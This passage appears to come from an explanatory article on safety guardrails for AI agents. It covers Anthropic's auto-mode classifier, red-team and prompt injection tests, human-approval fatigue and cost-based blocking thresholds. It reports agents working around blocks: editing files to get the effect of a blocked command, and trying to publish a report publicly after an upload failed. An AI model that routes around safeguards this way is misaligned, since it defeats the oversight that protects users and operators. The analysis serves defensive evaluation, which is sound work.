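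The 17% figure matters most here and is also the least certain. If it represents nine misses out of 52 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should receive. A guardrail usually does better on the cases its designers worked with than on new ones.

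In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The shop has the same problem when a customer writes "sort out my order", so its launch list has the customer press a button to confirm a cancellation.

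*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, found much worse results. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk level was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because the classifier doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

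Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differed. That is fair, since they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose. But the results suggest that a guardrail built from past failures can have large gaps. When an agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the underlying files instead, which had the same effect. A rule prohibited that effect, but the classifier didn't check those edits.

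Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, most directly tested whether fixing known failures helps with new ones. Over two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that Anthropic's classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

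This is encouraging, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to the held-out attacks. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. One company wrote both sets, so they may resemble each other more than next year's failures will resemble this year's. These figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the project a pilot and gives no miss rates.

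Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

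The comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users also chose their own mode, and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Then manual mode's 6.3% would be 63 harmful sessions and auto mode's 2.4% would be 72, so auto mode would have done slightly worse.

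In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no checks, so the models themselves resisted almost every attack and the test shows little about auto mode's classifier. The test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when the reviewer checked its actions.

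The testers had optimised those attacks against an older Claude model. Research generally finds that attackers who adapt to a known defence get past it much more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Anthropic, which sells the product, published all the results above except those from Ji and colleagues.

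### Two correct blocks in a hundred

Whether a false-positive rate of 0.4% is acceptable depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. Nobody has a good estimate of that share for ordinary use. In *SNARE* (2026), a coding agent did something overeager in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but the researchers designed those tasks to provoke such behavior.

If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. A classifier that misses 17% of those blocks 83. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000, so only about 2% of the actions it blocks are dangerous. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

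| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks per million actions | False blocks per million actions | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The number of false blocks barely changes from row to row, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. As an agent gets safer, its guardrail has fewer harmful actions to block, so a larger share of its blocks are mistakes, even if the guardrail works as well as before.

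The most important measure for users is how often a session gets interrupted. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 actions has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of at least one false block, if false blocks are independent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports a lower figure for one customer, Gusto, which sells software to small businesses. About 10% of its sessions included a block of any kind. Gusto's sessions may be short, since sessions of about 26 actions would produce that figure at the same false-positive rate, or the false blocks may cluster in a few sessions.

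A false block in auto mode usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and tries something else. Users can therefore tolerate thousands of false blocks. If each one ended the session, users would probably turn auto mode off, as many had already done with the permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

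The two stages also show how Anthropic weighed missed dangerous actions against false blocks. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 93 dangerous actions and about 85,000 harmless ones per million. Adding the second stage lets through about ten more dangerous actions but avoids about 81,000 false blocks, or roughly 8,000 for each additional dangerous action. That tradeoff seems reasonable if a missed action deletes a test file, but less so if it deletes a production database.

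A guardrail that blocks earlier in a task also has to avoid too many false alarms. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a working folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine until the last. The paper's guardrail tries to predict where a series of actions is heading. It had the best balance of safety and usefulness in the paper's live test, but it still lost 9.62% of task utility, and its safety rate was only 72.92%.

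### What a human approver adds

If classifiers miss this much, another option is to let a person make the final decision. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

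Reviewers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Reviewers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh reviewers approved more than four in five commands.

The counts also show how little the testers would have added as a backup.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
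|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If either a person or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Paid testers working on somebody else's code have little to lose, so engineers protecting their own database would probably do better. The study also didn't test a reviewer who sees only the few cases that a classifier flags as doubtful. Still, it is strong evidence against relying on human approval for protection when people must review a stream of mostly harmless actions.

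Other research supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time. Their scrutiny also declined, which suggests that they weren't just learning to trust a good agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

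People pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole job, and there are far fewer plans to read.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests treating human attention as a limited resource. The shop's agent proposes about 285 refunds a day. If staff can check 60 properly, the engineers should send them the 60 that most need a person and let fixed rules handle the rest. Each request should show what the customer paid, any earlier refunds and the reason for this one, so that the reviewer doesn't have to guess what "approve" will do.

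### When a repair makes things worse

A guardrail can also send a bad answer back for repair, as the shop does with wrong return deadlines. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 426 answers that had scored too low on qualities such as safety, privacy and reliability.

When the original model revised its own answers using detailed feedback, 169 of the 426 still fell short after up to three attempts. Of these, 21 (12.4%) were worse than the original answers. That is only about 5% of the 426, but the shop should check a repaired answer again before sending it. A separate model trained for safety brought 96.9% of the answers up to standard, but their average usefulness fell by 22.3%. A shop reply repaired this way might no longer contain the wrong deadline, but it might not answer the customer's question.

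Repairing tool calls worked better. Checking each call and letting the agent revise its plan reduced unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.1%, with about 2% false positives and no loss in completed tasks. No agent switched to a different unsafe action in 31 revised plans, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Verma and colleagues also work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, and they used the product's own scoring to judge whether an answer had improved.

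Agents look for another way when something stops them, so a blocked agent could realistically switch to another unsafe action. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload to a company drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt. At the shop, cancelling an order might trigger an automatic refund. An agent that isn't allowed to refund a late parcel could then cancel the order instead, and the customer would get neither the coat nor an explanation. The engineers should therefore check what the agent does after each block, as well as whether the block was correct.

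### How many false blocks a severe failure justifies

Suppose a false block costs the shop $10 on average, counting staff time and the occasional customer who gives up. The shop should block an action when the expected harm prevented is greater than the expected cost of a false block. If p is the chance that the action is harmful, H is the harm and C is the cost of a false block, this means blocking when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + H).

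| Failure | Harm | Block if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of customer records | $15,000 | 0.07% |
| Forbidden refund on a coat | $180 | 5% |
| $5 too much postage | $5 | 67% |

The shop should therefore set a separate false-positive target for each guardrail, accepting about 1,500 false blocks to stop one leak, 18 to stop one forbidden refund, and none to save $5 on postage.

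This also determines whether the refund guardrail at the start was worth having. If the refunds were for $180 coats, its 18 correct blocks a week saved $3,240 and its 99 false blocks cost $990. With the same error rates, a guardrail that blocked 18 postage errors of $5 each would save $90 and still cost $990.

Even a severe failure doesn't justify any number of false blocks. Suppose the shop would otherwise have one leak every two years, and it adds a classifier with auto mode's error rates to check one email per session for leaks. Over two years, the classifier would wrongly block about 8,300 emails, at a cost of $83,000, for an 83% chance of stopping a $15,000 leak. These figures leave out the harm to customers, but the shop has better options anyway. A fixed rule on who can receive an email has almost no false positives. The engineers could also have the agent rewrite each blocked email,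 so that the customer only waits a few seconds longer. Each false block might then cost 10 cents, for a total of $830.

The formula gives every false block the same weight, but a false block does more harm when it annoys people enough that they switch the guardrail off. The shop should limit the total number of false blocks across all guardrails, as well as judging each guardrail separately.

### Loosening, merging and retiring guardrails

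Teams tend to add guardrails after failures and rarely remove them. Auto mode started with more than twenty block rules, and by late November Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation listed about 45 default blocks. One of the newer entries covers posting a link with private data in its URL, which would have been hard to foresee.

The same list includes a rule that Anthropic later loosened. In March, auto mode blocked an agent from pushing changes directly to the main version of a project. By November, it allowed this in the repository the user was working in, but still checked the content of the push for things such as secrets. The repository's own protection for its main version also still applied. Anthropic probably reasoned that pushing was not itself harmful and that other controls now covered the harmful cases.

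Giving a rule more information can also reduce false alarms without weakening the rule. For example, a command that discards unsaved changes is dangerous only when there are changes to lose. Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes first and passes the result to the classifier. Adding the Christmas extension to the shop's deadline check had the same effect. Engineers should try adding information before they loosen a threshold.

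Loosening a guardrail makes sense when most of its blocks are wrong, the failure it guards against is mild enough for those wrong blocks to matter, and no better information is available. A long record of human approvals is weak evidence that the blocks were wrong. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a rule adjusted to match their approvals may reflect only their fatigue. Before loosening a rule, the shop should have someone who wasn't on duty judge a random sample of the blocked actions without knowing what the original reviewer decided.

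The shop should consider merging two guardrails when one blocks almost nothing that the other would miss. Suppose it first built the guardrail that stops refunds after 40 in an hour, then added the daily cap of $9,000. With the cap in place, the hourly stop no longer reduces the most the shop can lose in a day. But reaching 40 refunds in an hour is still an early sign that something is wrong, so the engineers could replace the stop with an alert, which wouldn't block honest customers.

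Retiring a guardrail is safest when the failure it prevents can no longer happen, for example because the agent no longer has the tool. If another control now prevents the failure, the engineers should first replay every saved failure and its variants with the old guardrail switched off. They can then run the guardrail in observe-only mode for a few weeks and switch it back on if it flags something harmful that nothing else caught. The regression tests should stay after the guardrail is gone, because a new model could bring the failure back.

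A guardrail that hasn't blocked anything for a year may still be useful. Leaks are severe but rare, so the shop should expect a guardrail against them to go a year without blocking one. The rule that limits the agent's emails to the address on the account costs almost nothing to run, so the shop should keep it however rarely it blocks an email. If a classifier against the same leak needs weekly maintenance and wrongly blocks 80 emails a week, the shop should check at every review that it is still worth keeping.

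Some people need stricter settings than the default. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode and checks every action himself when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both kept human review for a few actions with serious consequences, where a person still has a reason to read carefully. For the shop, that would mean having staff approve any email containing personal data, even after it lets the agent send receipts and delivery updates without approval.
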